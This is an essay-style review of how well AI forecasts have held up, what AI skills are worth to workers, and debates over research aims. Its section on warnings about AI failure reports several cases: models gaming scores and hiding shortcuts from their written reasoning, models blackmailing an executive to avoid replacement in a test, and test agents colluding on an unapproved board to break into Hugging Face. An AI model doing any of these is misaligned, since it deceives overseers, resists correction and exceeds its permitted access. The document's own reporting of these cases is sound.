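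These surveys do little to narrow down when AGI will arrive, but they give some reason not to dismiss an early arrival as absurd. In 2016, researchers gave a 10% chance that machines would be able to do every task within nine years, and in the 2023 survey they gave the same chance of this happening by 2027.

### Forecasts of particular abilities

People get more practice at predicting what AI will be able to do next, because the answers arrive within a few years. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts to predict dangers to humanity and many nearer events. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and the institute scored the forecasts on those questions in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

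Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities they had given to outcomes that later occurred. On MATH, a set of competition problems, AI reached scores that superforecasters had given a 9.3% chance and experts 21.4%. Both groups also underestimated AI's scores on two tests of general knowledge and reading. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

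If the four results had been unrelated, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500. But the same advances in language models led to all four, so the forecasters may have made one large mistake. They weren't pessimistic about all technology, since they expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was.

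Forecasters gave the Olympiad result a tiny probability, but it was less of a turning point than that suggests. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the five problems AI solved were no harder than ones it could already do, and that the sixth, which it failed, was far harder. Forecasters had mostly missed the gradual progress of the preceding three years.

A different group did better over a shorter period. Around the end of 2024, 421 people, mostly in the early years of a career in AI, predicted where several measures would stand a year later. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median answers with the results:

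| Measure | When asked | Forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended machine-learning problems (RE-Bench; skilled person = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Repairs to real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Professional hacking contests (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple office tasks on a computer (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
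| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |

OpenAI announced a much stronger model, o3, while the survey was open, which helped the later entrants. Even so, the forecasters correctly predicted that the top FrontierMath score would rise from 2% to 40%, which is hard to dismiss as luck. They did worse at predicting revenue, which matters more to near-term advocates. Half of them expected machines to be able to do every task by 2030, yet they predicted only about half the revenue that the three companies earned. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's main problem, but only 0.6% did.

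In the 2022 tournament, neither individual forecasters nor their combined forecasts beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Collective forecasts work well in many other fields. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions, in which events mostly happened as often as crowds had predicted, though forecasts on some highly consequential subjects were systematically biased.

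The best-known trend used to predict AI progress is METR's time horizon. In March 2025, METR reported that the length of software task that leading models could complete with 50% success had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At 80% success, the best model of the time could complete tasks that take a person about 15 minutes. If the trend had held, two more doublings would have raised that to an hour by the spring of 2026. In May 2026, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The comparison is rough because METR has changed its tasks since the 2025 report, but it implies that task length kept growing, as the trend predicted, and doubled about every four months instead of every seven.

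That figure came out during a survey of the institute's panel. When the record was an hour and a half, the median expert had predicted 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. METR's new figure nearly reached that with seven months to go. The same experts gave even odds of an eight-hour horizon by 2030, and superforecasters by 2028. At the recent pace of about tenfold a year, the horizon would grow from three hours to eight in about five months. At the slower pace of the years before 2024, it would take about ten months. Most of the panel evidently expected progress to slow, but it had not yet done so.

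### Who expected the mathematics of 2026

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI heard rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and it set its newest model on all the open ones. According to OpenAI's account, which Willison quotes, its agents resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, about 88 hours after the first agent started. Kakaes writes in *Transformation* that there were 10,000 agents. OpenAI had not tried its model on the problem until that week, so outsiders could hardly have predicted when it would be solved.

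They could have known that something like this was becoming likely. In November 2025, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 38% chance of "yes" to *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020). A small group of forecasters was further off on another Metaculus question, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), which requires AI to work alone and a journal to publish the result. In mid-2026, their median answer was still December 2035.

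The Forecasting Research Institute's panel had estimated the chance that AI would help solve a Millennium Prize Problem. The median forecast was about 20% by 2030 among both experts and superforecasters, and 60% by 2040 among experts. In the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains how he reached 2% by 2027, 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040. His first figure was low because the Clay Institute must accept the solution and waits at least two years after publication to do so, which meant a proof had to be published by the end of 2025. The 2% will probably prove a good forecast of the prize, although the mathematics was done well before 2027.

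Mayland's higher figures relied on a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. At the beginning of 2025, Hassabis said that the company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem, and the press later suggested that he meant Navier–Stokes. AI resolved that problem about twenty months after the remark, but the AI was OpenAI's, not DeepMind's. Mayland had to decide whether Hassabis was exaggerating, and he thought other panellists had given the remark too little weight. People inside the laboratories did know something useful, but outsiders could not easily tell it from advertising.

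Hardly anyone expected the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November. Williams notes that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently guessed 2050 for an AI-assisted proof. Superforecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. Yet there had been warnings in the preceding months. In May, an OpenAI model settled a well-known conjecture about distances between points. *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026) describes the reaction in July when AI resolved the Jacobian conjecture. In October, OpenAI released 706 results at once.

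*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the Metaculus forecast for a proof stood in the 2040s in July and at 2035 just before the announcement, though some entries were probably out of date. Claude had put the chance of a proof within 40 days at 0.05%. Within a week of the announcement, bettors went from giving a 5% chance to giving over 50% that someone would resolve P versus NP, a central problem of computer science, before 2028. Mowshowitz thought 5% had been too low but called the jump an overreaction.

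### Warnings about how AI would fail

Early warnings about advanced AI often focused more on what a machine would do if its makers stated its goal badly than on when such machines would arrive. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, wrote in 1960 that people should be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. In 2014 the computer scientist Stuart Russell described the problem as getting "exactly what you ask for, not what you want". When Grace and colleagues presented Russell's argument to researchers in 2023, 54% called the problem very important or one of the most important in the field. Most did not think that working on it was more valuable at the time than working on other problems in AI.

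A warning that gives no date can't be proved wrong by the passage of time, so it deserves credit only if it was specific. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) gave a specific warning in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They imagined a cleaning robot that is rewarded when it sees no mess, so it switches off its own vision. They called this reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. The same year, OpenAI trained a program to collect points in a boat-racing game, and the boat went round in circles hitting the same targets without finishing the race.

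Language models later did the same thing in work that people cared about. In June 2025 METR reported that OpenAI's o3 had gamed the scoring in about 30% of its attempts at one set of AI research tasks. When asked to make a program faster, it sometimes tampered with the clock instead. On a broader set of tasks, METR found this in fewer than 1% of attempts. One possible reason for the gap is that the model could read the scoring code in the first set. The theory had predicted this kind of failure, but nobody could have used it to predict the rate.

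Safety researchers also feared that training models not to take shortcuts would teach them to stop mentioning the shortcuts instead, and this has happened. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run that accidentally penalised a model for shortcuts it mentioned in its written reasoning. Shortcuts the model mentioned fell by 61%, while those it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

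A second warning was that systems would use means nobody had asked for. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro argued that almost any goal gives a capable system reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. In 2025, Anthropic tested models from several developers in a fictional scenario where a company was about to replace them, and many blackmailed an executive to prevent it. Anthropic had deliberately left the models few other options, so the experiment doesn't show how often models would do this in other situations.

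In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unapproved message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. The incident was a real case of both warnings combined, in systems that people had tried to contain.

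Other warnings have fared worse. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that is asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis and converts the solar system into computing material to do it. Claude has now helped to prove the hypothesis, and its developer simply published the result. Bostrom meant to illustrate the danger of giving an immensely capable agent a single goal, and Claude is neither that capable nor built that way. His example is still fine as an illustration, but it was wrong about what would come with the proof. Yudkowsky nevertheless called the proof the danger sign that people had named in advance. Williams says the ability behind it might not extend far beyond subjects like mathematics and programming.

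Much of the early theory assumed a machine that pursues an explicit goal with perfect consistency. Omohundro expected such a machine to guard against faking its own success, because it would care about actually achieving its goal. Models trained on human text are less consistent. They usually understand what the user wants, which some people had expected to be the hard part, but they sometimes cheat anyway. When METR asked o3 whether this kind of cheating matched the user's intentions, o3 said it did not.

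Yudkowsky's prediction that an AI could rapidly rewrite itself into a superintelligence is also untested. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who has written about extinction, told Wiblin (2026) that self-improving AI probably won't set off such an intelligence explosion, though he still finds one credible. No AI has tried to take over the world. Researchers in the 2023 survey considered eleven traits that AI might have in 2043, and acting to gain power was the only one with a median probability below 50%.

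### Sceptics and near-term forecasters

Sceptics' predictions should face the same test. In his 2025 Tyrannosaurus essay, Newport argued that people with engineering experience can study the latest developments and predict the near future from real evidence. He cited the weakness of coding models, but that evidence was soon out of date. By the end of that year the leading models could fix about 81% of the faults in the software test above, and by May 2026 one model could usually finish three-hour programming tasks. Newport may have described the models' weakness at the time fairly, but he also inferred from it how far they had to go.

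In *Don't Believe The Hype!*, Andrew Ng told readers that AI able to do any intellectual task a person can is "still decades away or longer". As evidence, he said he would not trust a leading model on its own to prioritise his calendar, screen CVs or choose lunch, and that one of his teams had needed a lot of customisation to build a decent CV screener. It is too early to judge his forecast, but it is more confident than that of the institute's panel, which gave a roughly 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Ng's observation about customisation was useful to his readers regardless of when AGI arrives.

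Enthusiasts have often been too early. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five public predictions, and only the one about an Olympiad gold medal had come true on time. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021, and Elon Musk had expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site picks high-profile predictions, so the results describe famous people's boldest claims, not forecasters in general. Hinton's prediction is still a caution for anyone choosing a career, because he understood the technology very well and was making a near-term forecast about a particular job.

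Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, has shortened his forecast for advanced AI. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he gave even odds that AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and that it could learn on the job as well as a person does by 2032. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to use models for his own production work, and found that they didn't improve with practice as his human editors had. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he wrote that earlier that year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

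Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who has long predicted slower progress, expects it to take longer. In a debate on Patel's podcast two weeks later, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median for full automation was 2040. In July, Ord's median for transformative AI was 2038. He defines transformative AI as AI able to take over the world and at least double the pace of science. The three forecasts are about different events, so their dates are only loosely comparable.

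Patel's strongest new evidence is mathematics, where a computer can check every answer. His 2025 objection concerned work like editing, which an employee learns over months and where success is a matter of taste. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't show that AI has overcome that obstacle. It helps his case only if AI that is good at checkable work can speed up AI research enough to find the missing ability. METR's evidence for such a speed-up comes mostly from tasks with clear answers. Patel and Erdil can reasonably disagree about the same proofs, but even Erdil's median falls within the working life of most people now starting a career.

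### Which answers were partly within reach

Short-term accuracy has not shown whose long-term predictions to trust. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on the questions that had resolved was almost unrelated to the risk they saw by 2100. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that specialists and superforecasters argued for four months with an incentive to persuade each other, but neither group moved the other much. In the survey about 2025, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 and people who expected them later were about equally accurate about that year.

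Near-term advocates therefore have their best case on the long-range question of when AGI will arrive. Experts will probably not agree on a year before AGI arrives, and a plan that depends on one person's median estimate is fragile. The spread of predicted dates is still informative, because it is a reason not to be certain that AGI is close or that it is a lifetime away.

The case against trusting AI forecasts is weak when they concern what AI will be able to do in the next year or two. People who extended measured trends came close on several tests, and when they missed, they more often expected too little progress. Forecasting is harder when nobody regularly measures progress or when success depends on a discovery. Forecasts of what AI would be able to do have also been poor guides to how much revenue it would bring in or what would happen to radiologists.

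The fourth premise is mostly false for predictions about kinds of failure. Researchers predicted years ahead that systems trained on a score would learn to game it, because the argument depended on how training works, not on when anyone would build a powerful model. That gave developers time to look for the problem, though it didn't give them a solution. Researchers can't yet use the same reasoning to predict how often a much more capable system would behave this way, or whether people could stop it.

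The next questions from the 2022 tournament come due in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%, while Patel now expects AI to match the best experts in every field by the same year.

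## What skill in using AI is worth and how long it lasts

People who distrust all these forecasts still have to decide what to learn this year and which tools to buy. The strongest version of near-term advocates' advice for them is to watch what AI does for others in similar work, try the promising uses without spending much time or money, and keep the ones that prove useful. This advice doesn't assume that AGI is far away. Its value depends on how much skill in using AI is worth and how long it stays useful.

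### Chin's method

Cedric Chin worked out his method after a year and a half of reading about earlier technology booms, including railways, oil and the personal computer. His essay for Commoncog starts from the premise that attention is limited, and adds that people should be able to name the outcome they want from anything they read. The method itself has three steps:

1. Ignore all opinions, analysis, predictions and scenarios about AI, however clever or well placed the author.
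2. Read only detailed reports by people who have used AI for something. Consider who they are and what they were trying to do, and skip any forecasts mixed in with the report.
3. Use each report to answer four questions, which Chin takes from Vaughn Tan, a consultant and business academic. What new outcomes does the report suggest? What could I do in response? How much would each outcome be worth to me? What causes what?

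The answers should lead to a test. Chin had read reports by people who used AI to write small programs for themselves, including one who built accounting software for an unusual tax situation. He concluded that he could remove some dull, repetitive work from his own business the same way. Each tool would take him a few days at most, so he would lose little time if one failed, and he built some.

Chin was more cautious about having AI agents build software on their own. Sam Schillace, a deputy chief technology officer at Microsoft, had described teams that produced working software without any person writing or reviewing the code. They had needed about six months to build the system that kept the agents on track. Chin thought this was worth far more than his small tools, but he suggested first trying an experiment that would take less effort, in which agents rebuild a well-known open-source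 program and use its existing tests to check the copy.

Chin gives several reasons for ignoring forecasts. He thinks successful business people adapt to the future faster than others, rather than predicting it better. A new technology affects trades unevenly, and nobody in 1999 could have predicted that the internet would threaten taxi drivers. Many people write about AI to attract an audience, which fear helps them do, and others write to calm themselves. Reading their work also takes time that readers could spend on experiments, from which they would learn about their own situation.

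This last reason is the most persuasive, because it would hold even if some forecasts were good. The taxi example doesn't favour Chin's method over forecasting. A driver in 1999 who read only detailed reports of internet use would also have missed the threat, since nobody was yet hailing cars with a phone. Reports of use are reliable but late, because they describe what has already worked for someone. The delay matters little to a business that can copy a new tool within a week, but it is expensive for one that has just signed a ten-year lease on a call centre.

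Chin writes for business people and excludes investors, but the two groups overlap. A company that spends six months building a system for AI agents is making an investment, and so is a worker who takes a year off to retrain.

### Why Chin let some opinion back in

Chin later revised the method. Commoncog's *The Sensemaking Series* (2026), which summarises his three essays on the subject, admits that the first version "isn't good enough". The second essay, Commoncog's *How Experts Sensemake*, uses a theory to explain the problem. The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues published the theory in 2007 after research for the US military. They argued that people notice facts only within a frame, a story that explains the situation. In one example, a sergeant saw a single enemy tank take cover in the desert and reported it. A general saw the same tank, knew that tanks seldom operate alone,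 and found the rest of a camouflaged company.

People risk keeping a frame after it stops fitting, because the frame makes contrary evidence look like noise. Reading only reports of how AI is used doesn't prevent this, since a reader with the wrong frame will dismiss the reports that matter.

Chin's third essay, Commoncog's *How to Improve at Sensemaking AI?*, describes how this happened among programmers, including himself. Some programmers refuse to use AI. Others use it but review every line it writes. A third group is trying to build "software dark factories", where AI agents write, check and release the code. Chin sympathised with the careful reviewers and found the third group hard to believe. He changed his mind after a senior engineer told him that he wasn't taking the implications of cheap code seriously enough. This was an opinion, which Chin would have ignored if he had followed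 the first version of his method.

Chin now recommends reading opinion pieces sparingly, and for their assumptions rather than their predictions. People can develop a rival frame alongside their own without accepting it. He also suggests collecting 10 to 20 cases of how earlier technologies spread. He still expects most predictions to be wrong. But a programmer can ask what would follow if dark factories worked without predicting that they will, and Chin says the possible effect on a programmer's career is too large to ignore.

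### Ng's case for building now

Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research project and the online-course company Coursera, has held the near-term view for over a decade. In 2015 he said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. The comparison implies both that the problem is far away and that nobody can usefully work on it yet. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, since people can sometimes prepare early for a distant problem.

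His practical advice covers a much shorter period. In the Masters of Scale talk *Andrew Ng on winning the AI race*, he told a business audience to take AI and "what may be possible in the next six to 12 months" and build something valuable. He objected to "wait for AGI" thinking, which leaves today's problems for a future machine to solve. Even if that machine arrives, a company that waits for it loses the savings it could have made in the meantime.

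Ng also explained how to choose a task, using criteria that a manager can check without an opinion about superintelligence. AI is more likely to succeed if the work is mostly text and the system can get the same information a person would need. It also helps if someone can write the procedure down, because a developer can then turn it into steps for the AI to follow. For an essay, the steps might be to write an outline, do research, write a draft and then criticise it.

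Ng mainly recommended that workers and students learn to program with AI's help. He thought people would look back on the advice not to learn programming as some of the worst career advice ever given. He said that on his own teams, marketers, recruiters and finance staff who could program were far more effective than those who couldn't. Ng has an interest in giving this advice because he co-founded companies that teach these subjects. People who choose to learn programming may also differ from their colleagues in other ways. His advice also depends on AI continuing to work better for people who understand code.

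In his newsletter in January 2026, Ng complained that companies were claiming to be close to AGI by setting a low bar for it. He said this misled high-school students, who avoided subjects they thought AGI would soon make pointless, and chief executives, who chose projects expecting AI to be more capable in a year or two than was likely. He proposed a stricter test, in which an AI would use a computer over several days to learn a job and do it as well as a skilled professional.

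Ng can advise people to build with what works in the next year without forecasting when AGI will arrive. His reassurance to students, however, relies on his expectation that AGI is decades away. A student who gives up accountancy because of a rumour about AGI may be making a serious mistake, but one who trains as an accountant because of Ng's expectation is also relying on a long-range forecast.

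### How much AI adds to people's work

In the best-known study of AI at work, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond examined more than 5,000 customer support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant in stages, which let them compare agents who had it with agents who didn't yet. The assistant was trained on past conversations, including those of the best agents, and suggested what to ask and how to explain the answer. Leigh (2026), in *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital*, reports that productivity rose by 15% overall and by around 30% among less experienced and less skilled agents. With the assistant, agents two months into the job matched agents with six months' experience.

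An early version of the study found an average gain of 14% in problems solved per hour, according to *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023). *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023) notes that the most skilled agents got little help. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a newer field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, which also found that an assistant made support agents faster. The agents took a larger part in the conversation, and customers had to send fewer pictures of the problem. The agents were still faster later in a chat, when they were no longer using the assistant.

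These results are a good reason for a company to buy such a tool but a weaker reason for a worker to study AI, because the agents gained from having the assistant, not from being especially good at using it. The assistant gave beginners some of what experienced agents already knew, which reduced the advantage of experience. Leigh describes a randomised experiment with a similar result, in which access to AI closed about three-quarters of the productivity gap between more and less educated workers.

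For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR studied 16 experienced programmers as they completed 246 tasks on large projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Afterwards, the programmers still thought AI had made them about 20% faster.

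A second METR trial, with later models, did not find the slowdown seen in the first. It began in August 2025 and included 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that AI cut the time spent on tasks by 18% for the ten programmers who had also taken part in the first trial, and by 4% for the newcomers. Both confidence intervals include no effect, running from 38% faster to 9% slower for the returning programmers and from 15% faster to 9% slower for the newcomers.

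The true gains were probably larger, because the programmers who valued AI most didn't take part. Lower pay was one reason, since METR had cut it from $150 to $50 an hour, but many people also refused to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the participants held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks on which METR had forbidden it. METR calls the results very weak evidence for the size of the speed-up, though it thinks programmers were probably faster with AI by early 2026 than they had been a year before.

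The finding that people misjudge their own gains has held up better, because it is more about users than models. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers between February and April how AI had changed their work. The median answer was that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. People spend some of the time they save on things that were hardly worth doing before, such as an interactive chart that a project doesn't need.

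Even those lower figures may be too high. METR's staff, who know about the earlier misjudgement, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could see the published work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. A separate METR note (2026) used records of seven staff members' work with a coding agent to estimate that the agent had made those tasks 1.5 to 13 times as fast. Its author treats the figures as a soft upper limit because people give AI the tasks that suit it best.

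A company can also lose part of the gain from faster programming before it reaches customers. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compared 718 companies that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools made programmers more productive, but output rose by less. When companies used AI agents, colleagues took longer to review the code, commented on it more and sent more of it back. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports that developers with AI write much more code without a matching increase in new software releases. According to O'Reilly, the testing company CircleCI found that its customers' automated checks ran 59% more often, while the median team's activity on the main version of its code fell by 7%.

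In companies like these, the scarce skill is checking AI's work, and better models have not yet removed the need for it. In November 2026, Hong gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

### What employers pay for

Workers who learn to use AI may make their employer richer without earning more themselves. The highest estimates of the pay premium for AI skills come from comparing job advertisements. According to the magazine Success (2026), the consultancy PwC put the premium at 25% in 2024, 57% in 2025 and 62% in 2026, based on more than a billion advertisements in 27 countries.

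A raw pay gap like this also reflects other differences between the jobs. Large companies and senior positions pay more, and they are also more likely to ask for AI skills. NextChapter's *AI Skills Salary Premium*, a career company's analysis from December 2026, found a gap of 46.7% in advertised US pay, which fell to 19.8% among jobs with the same function, level and industry.

Koll, Li and Tavares (2026), economists at the International Monetary Fund, compared jobs in the same occupation, industry, company and county in *New Skills, Higher Pay?*. They used more than 53 million US job advertisements from 2020 to 2024. Jobs that listed skills for using AI offered about 4% more pay, and those that listed skills for developing it offered about 9% more.

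Estimates of the salary premium for AI skills can vary widely with the method used. Xiang (2026), in *Digital Skill Premia, Wage Dispersion, and Skill Complementarity*, found a raw premium of 26% to 44% for AI and machine-learning skills in 6.9 million job advertisements from Chinese listed companies. The premium fell to 1.1% when Xiang compared only jobs whose advertised salary ranges were equally wide, and to between 17% and 18% when Xiang instead trimmed extreme salaries.

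| Study | Raw premium | Premium after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| PwC, 27 countries, reported by Success | 62% | Not given |
| NextChapter, United States | 46.7% | 19.8% |
| Xiang, China | 26–44% | 1.1%, or 17–18% by another method |
| Koll and colleagues, United States | Not given | About 4% for using AI, 9% for developing it |

The 4% premium is the best guide to what skill in using AI was worth to an American worker, because it comes from the closest comparison and separates users from developers. But the advertisements end in 2024, before coding agents became widespread, and the premium may have grown since. None of these studies shows how taking a course would change a particular person's pay.

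Many employers now treat AI skills as part of the job. A survey by the pay-data company Payscale found that 61% of organisations had added AI skills to existing roles, while 55% had made no change to pay because of them, according to EconoTimes' *Payscale Survey Finds 55% of Organizations Made No AI Pay Changes*. CBS News' *AI skills are in demand, but don't always command a pay premium* reported a similar pattern earlier in 2026. Learning these skills helps some workers keep a job they might otherwise lose, and comparing salaries doesn't measure that benefit.

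Competition can also reduce the premium. *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (2026) found that exposure to generative AI went with higher pay in occupations where few people were competing for jobs, but that this premium shrank where competition was intense. The study measured how exposed each occupation was, not how well individuals used AI. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that an AI skill will keep raising pay once everyone has learned it.

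### How long an advantage lasts

In *Don't Treat AI's Skillset as Static* (2026), on the blog Philosophical Multicore, Michael Dickens argues that people plan too much around AI's present abilities, when AI keeps gaining new abilities as well as improving its old ones. Before 2021 it couldn't write working code, and for some time afterwards it could write only short pieces that a person had to check. By 2025 it could write code on its own. Dickens is therefore sceptical of any plan lasting several years in which AI does what it is good at now and people do the rest, because AI may be able to do the rest too by the time the plan is finished.

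Dickens's main example is the "LLM whisperers" of 2023, who got more out of large language models (LLMs) than most people could by phrasing requests in special ways, which some had worked hard to learn. Within a couple of years, people could simply tell a model what they wanted, and the special phrasing gave little advantage. He offers no measurements, but companies have a strong incentive to make models easier to use, so any skill at working around a model's faults could lose its value when the next version comes out.

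Users can also gain a lot just by switching to a newer model. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly gave participants either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, both Anthropic models, and eight hours to make a program for training AI run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight. This was a pilot with a single task, so the 1.8-fold speedup may not hold elsewhere. But anyone thinking of spending months learning to get the most from an older model should compare the likely benefit with that of waiting for a better one.

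Other skills should last longer. Researchers at Harvard Business School studied 78 workers who used AI for tasks outside their own field. O'Reilly reports that AI helped all of them about equally to come up with ideas, but those whose background was furthest from the subject did 13% worse than experts in it at carrying out the ideas. Knowing the subject still helped people use AI well. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues found that support agents who had worked with the assistant kept some of their gains when it broke down, so they had evidently learned something about the job itself.

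Relearning may be a lasting skill too. Chin interviewed a few senior engineers who were experimenting with dark factories, and noticed that nearly all those open to the idea had lived through an earlier change that overturned a basic assumption of their work. Many had seen cloud computing turn servers from expensive machines that people maintained for years into disposable ones they could start up when needed. This is a plausible reason to practise with new tools even if none of them lasts, though a few interviews can't establish that the earlier experience made these engineers more open.

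Dickens could reply that these findings concern past and present AI, and that a later model might also supply the subject knowledge. He applies the same reasoning to people who recommend learning a manual trade because AI will take over programming. He wouldn't be surprised if robots were better than the best human electricians by 2029. That is a guess, and he says the order in which AI will gain skills is hard to predict. But someone who becomes an electrician to be safe from AI is also guessing that robots won't surpass electricians soon.

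### A course that takes 200 hours

Suppose a course in using a particular AI tool takes 200 hours and then saves the worker 4 hours a week. The worker recovers those hours after 50 weeks. Now suppose that after 30 weeks a new version lets people who never took the course save the same 4 hours. By then the course has saved the worker 120 hours, 80 fewer than it took, and later savings don't close the gap because the worker would have had them without the course.

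To decide whether the course is worth taking, the worker therefore needs to consider the price, the weekly saving and how long the skill will make a difference. The last of these depends on how AI will change. Someone who signs up without thinking about it is in effect assuming that the skill will stay useful for at least 50 weeks.

The worker can decide whether to take the course with only a rough estimate of how long the skill will last. Suppose it will last either 30 weeks, saving 120 hours, or 100 weeks, saving 400. If the chance of the shorter life is *p*, the expected saving is 120*p* + 400(1 − *p*) hours, which equals the 200 hours of study when *p* is about 71%. The course is a good bet if the worker thinks the chance of early replacement is 50%, and a bad one if they think it is 80%. They need a more precise estimate only if the chance is close to 71%.

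The result also depends on how much of the course would still apply after a new version of the tool. If a quarter of the benefit came from learning to check the tool's work, the worker might still save 1 hour a week more than untrained colleagues after week 30. Recovering the remaining 80 hours would then take another 80 weeks, so the course would break even in week 110.

Someone who studies for 200 hours in the hope of higher pay puts in five weeks' work, at 40 hours a week. With a pay premium of 19.8%, they would earn back five weeks' pay in about 25 weeks, just before the new version arrived, but with a premium of 4% it would take 125 weeks. Whether a skill that lasts 30 weeks is worth learning for the pay therefore depends on which pay study is closer to the truth.

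Near-term advocates can fairly answer that this forecast is about one tool over a year or two, not about superintelligence, and that forecasters have done better over such short periods. They can also avoid most of the problem by choosing skills that take less time to learn. If a worker spends 10 hours learning something that saves 4 hours a week, they recover the time in less than three weeks, and almost no forecast would change the decision to learn it. This is the main strength of Chin's tests, which take a few days, and of Ng's advice to build for the next six to twelve months.

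Chin's more ambitious example is harder to settle without a forecast. He wasn't sure whether his business should spend six months building its own system for AI agents or wait until someone sold one. He can learn from reports of use what such a system does and how long other teams took to build theirs, but not how soon he will be able to buy one, which determines whether the six months would be wasted.

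Some firms have gained by making such a forecast. Chin describes how Hrishi Olickel and his colleagues, who were building a data analysis system, stopped writing code and instead wrote detailed specifications of 5,000 to 10,000 words. They bet that coming models would be able to turn these into working software, and they were right. If the models had improved more slowly, the team would have been left with long specifications and less code than its competitors.

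Longer commitments require longer forecasts. A student who spends five years training for a profession can't recover the cost within Ng's twelve months, so choosing a profession means considering when AI might be able to do the work, even if the only available answer is a wide range of dates.

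## Useful systems or general intelligence as the aim of AI research

AI researchers and their funders commit themselves for years when they choose a research aim. Since the early 1970s they have disagreed about what that aim should be. Some have wanted systems with a definite use, while others have wanted to understand and build general intelligence, even when nobody could name a use for the next step. Several of these decisions are now old enough for us to see their results.

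### The Lighthill report

In 1972 the Science Research Council, the main public funder of science in British universities, was receiving a growing number of applications to fund AI research. Its chairman asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician who worked mainly on fluid flow, for an outsider's view of the field. Lighthill spent two months reading and talking to researchers, and the council published his survey the next year with four replies.

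The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, 1973) sorted AI research by purpose. Lighthill approved of automation, which replaces people at particular tasks, and of computer models of the brain and nervous system. He was far more critical of everything in between, which he called "building robots". This included programs with no practical use and no direct connection with biology, such as those that played chess or conversed about stacks of imaginary blocks. He thought such work was worthwhile mainly if it helped automation or brain research, and that it had done little for either.

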